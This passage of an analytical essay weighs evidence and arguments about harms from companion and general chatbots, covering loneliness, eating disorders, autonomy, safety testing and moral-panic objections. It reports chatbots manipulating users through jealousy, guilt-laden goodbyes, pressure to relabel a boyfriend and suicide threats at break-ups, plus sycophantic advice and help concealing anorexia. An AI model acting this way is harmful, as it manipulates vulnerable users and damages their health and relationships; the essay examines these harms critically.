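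A companion chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term and still harm the user in the long term. It might make each evening less lonely but also make invitations easier to turn down, so that after a year the user receives fewer of them. The survey offers a little support for this worry, since using chatbots for companionship did not make up for the lower well-being of people with few close friends or relatives. But it collected data at only one point in time, so it could not show whether anyone's friendships were fading.

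### Whether the chatbot is the cause

Researchers on nearly all of these studies warn that they can't tell whether chatbot use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads people to chatbots. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but those problems may have been why they sought help from a chatbot.

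Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health might seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. That seems the most plausible account, but testing it will take studies that follow the same people over time.

Loneliness may not be the best predictor of who develops problems with AI. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports on a study of young people in which loneliness and number of friends barely predicted dependent use of AI, but feeling like a burden to others did predict it. Someone with many friends may still turn to a chatbot to avoid bothering them. In another study, summarised in Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, the most isolated teenagers were those who did not use AI at all. They were also the poorest, which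 may explain both their isolation and why they didn't use AI. The riskiest use was in a small group who gave AI human roles.

Comparing users with non-users would mix a thriving majority, a small group at risk and some isolated teenagers who never use the product. The average difference could be near zero even if the small group were badly harmed.

Selection also means that harmful replies disproportionately reach vulnerable people. Even if chatbots cause none of the loneliness among companion users, and lonely people simply seek them out, the people who receive a jealous message or a plea to stay will more often be those with few friends to help them laugh it off. Similarly, harmful replies about food will more often reach people who already have anorexia. A company can't excuse such replies by saying the customer was already unwell if it can predict that some of its customers will be.

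### Many moderate injuries and a few deaths

A teenager who dies may lose 60 years of life. Suppose a chatbot worsens a woman's eating disorder enough to reduce her quality of life by a tenth for two years. A health economist would count this as a loss of 0.2 healthy years, so 300 such cases would add up to the same 60 years. By this measure, moderate injuries could do more total harm than deaths if they are common enough.

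Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer loses anything comparable. By the same reasoning, perhaps no number of guilt-inducing goodbyes could outweigh one suicide.

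Scanlon's argument is convincing for the goodbyes, which each took up about a minute of people's time in the farewell experiments. It is much less so for a relapse into anorexia, which gravely harms the person who has it. Most people who refuse to weigh a spoiled football match against torture would still weigh a thousand serious illnesses against a death.

The weaker part of the argument for adding up injuries is its assumption that there are hundreds of real injuries for each death. The evidence so far consists of flagged conversations, correlations and a few individual accounts. This is a good reason to start counting injuries, but it doesn't yet show that the non-lethal harm is larger than the harm from deaths.

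### Waiting for deaths

Anorexia has an extremely high death rate compared with other mental disorders, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health, through starvation and suicide. It is also slow, and many people live with it for years before treatment. If a chatbot taught a 16-year-old in 2025 to hide her eating from her parents, and this contributed to her death, she might not die until the 2030s. By then nobody would have much reason to look for the transcript. A suicide that follows a long conversation with a chatbot is much easier to connect to the chatbot, so a regulator who counts deaths will notice suicides first, whichever harm is greater.

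The delay also makes it harder to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death. Most people with eating disorders don't die of them, and a girl who asks how to hide her meals is probably ill already. A sceptic could fairly say that anyone making this argument is asking regulators to act on deaths that may never happen, and that regulators could not attribute to a chatbot if they did.

That uncertainty matters less when prevention requires little sacrifice. Refusing to help a 13-year-old conceal an eating disorder deprives her of nothing she needs, so even a small chance of preventing years of illness justifies it. But this argument doesn't help against companion chatbots that act jealous, because it assumes that illness matters mainly for what it may lead to.

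### Lost autonomy and damaged relationships

Pressure from a chatbot can also be a concern when it causes no illness or death. The woman who started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" did so to placate a Character.AI companion. A product had pressured her into changing how she spoke about her own life. Many people would think this bad in itself, even if she was no less happy afterwards.

A counterargument is that people make small concessions to everyone they are fond of, and that it is presumptuous to tell a contented adult she has lost something. A man who finds his friends dull may prefer a chatbot companion to them. If he has thought about it and is happy with the result, it is hard to say what an outsider knows about his well-being that he doesn't.

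This reply defends his preference, but not the way a companion might have produced it. If the companion sulked whenever he went out until staying in became easier, his preference is poor evidence of what he would have chosen otherwise. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because he may not know why he stopped going out.

The case is stronger for the other people involved, whom discussions of user choice tend to leave out. Faisal describes a hedge-fund worker in Manhattan who uploads transcripts of his dates to Claude for analysis. The people he dated have no say in what Claude concludes about them. OpenAI's researchers warn that its chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions. When a sycophantic assistant persuades a husband that his wife is in the wrong, she bears much of the harm, and his decision to ask for advice can't count as her consent.

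### What suicide tests miss

A model can pass every suicide-safety test and still send a user messages begging her not to log off, or give her a meal plan of 1,000 calories a day. Testers who play suicidal users check whether the model detects the danger and refers them to help. They learn little about how it responds when a user mentions a boyfriend or asks whether she is allowed to eat butter.

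Suicide deserves priority because it is irreversible and companies have limited time and staff, but they have also begun to test for other harms. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, OpenAI's automated grading found that the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 97 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the previous version. Tests like these would probably catch a ChatGPT message expressing worry that a student would stop talking to it.

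The complaint is out of date, at least for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but it still applies to eating disorders, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention. OpenAI has separately worked on helping ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over many messages. It says this work covers self-harm and harm to others, and that it might try similar methods next in biology and cyber safety. Eating disorders would be an obvious addition, because they often come to light the same way, through a goal weight in one message and guilt about lunch in another.

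### Is it a moral panic?

Adults have worried in turn about young people and comics, television and video games, and much of that worry now looks foolish. Some claims about chatbots are similar. When Common Sense Media published its survey of teenagers, its chief executive, James Steyer, spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines," but 80 percent of the teenagers surveyed put real friendships first.

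Gallup's results also suggest that chatbots are far from the main influence on young people's lives. About 93 percent of respondents had a close friend they saw in person. Respondents with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a parent or other caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those in the opposite circumstances. No study has linked AI companions to a difference close to that size.

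Critics are right to call the claim that chatbots are making a generation lonely a panic, but transcripts and repeated tests support the narrower claim that particular products have produced messages no responsible company would want to send. Even a low rate of harm matters because, as Common Sense Media points out, a small percentage of a very large number of teenagers is still a lot of teenagers.

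Magazines and social media were promoting thinness long before ChatGPT, and social media may still be the bigger problem. In Gallup's study, watching short videos was the only online activity associated with lower life ratings after the researchers accounted for other factors, and 72 percent of young people scroll through short content. If a girl would have found the same diet on TikTok, getting it from a chatbot may have left her no worse off.

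A magazine editor in 1995 could not know that a particular reader had anorexia. A chatbot may have that information in the conversation, and it can adjust a diet to her weight, suggest what to tell her mother and offer a stricter version the next day. It could also use that information to recognize that she is ill and change its answer, which no magazine could do. The comparison with older media is a good reason not to treat chatbots as uniquely bad, but it does little to excuse a company that could easily have given a better reply.

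The hardest objection to answer is that adults are free to choose unhealthy relationships. The law rarely interferes when they stay with jealous partners. Many users also seem to understand the drawbacks of chatbots. In the Elon University survey, more than a third of people who use AI socially said their chatbot agrees with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness. They still use it for comfort, confidence and advice.

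As with Ani, this objection seems right for an adult who knowingly picks a jealous character, but not for children or for people who never asked for one. It is also weak when an illness distorts the choice, as when a man with BDD keeps asking whether his nose is crooked. And people who are free to choose an unhealthy relationship are also free to end it, so the objection doesn't justify a companion that responds to a break-up by threatening suicide.
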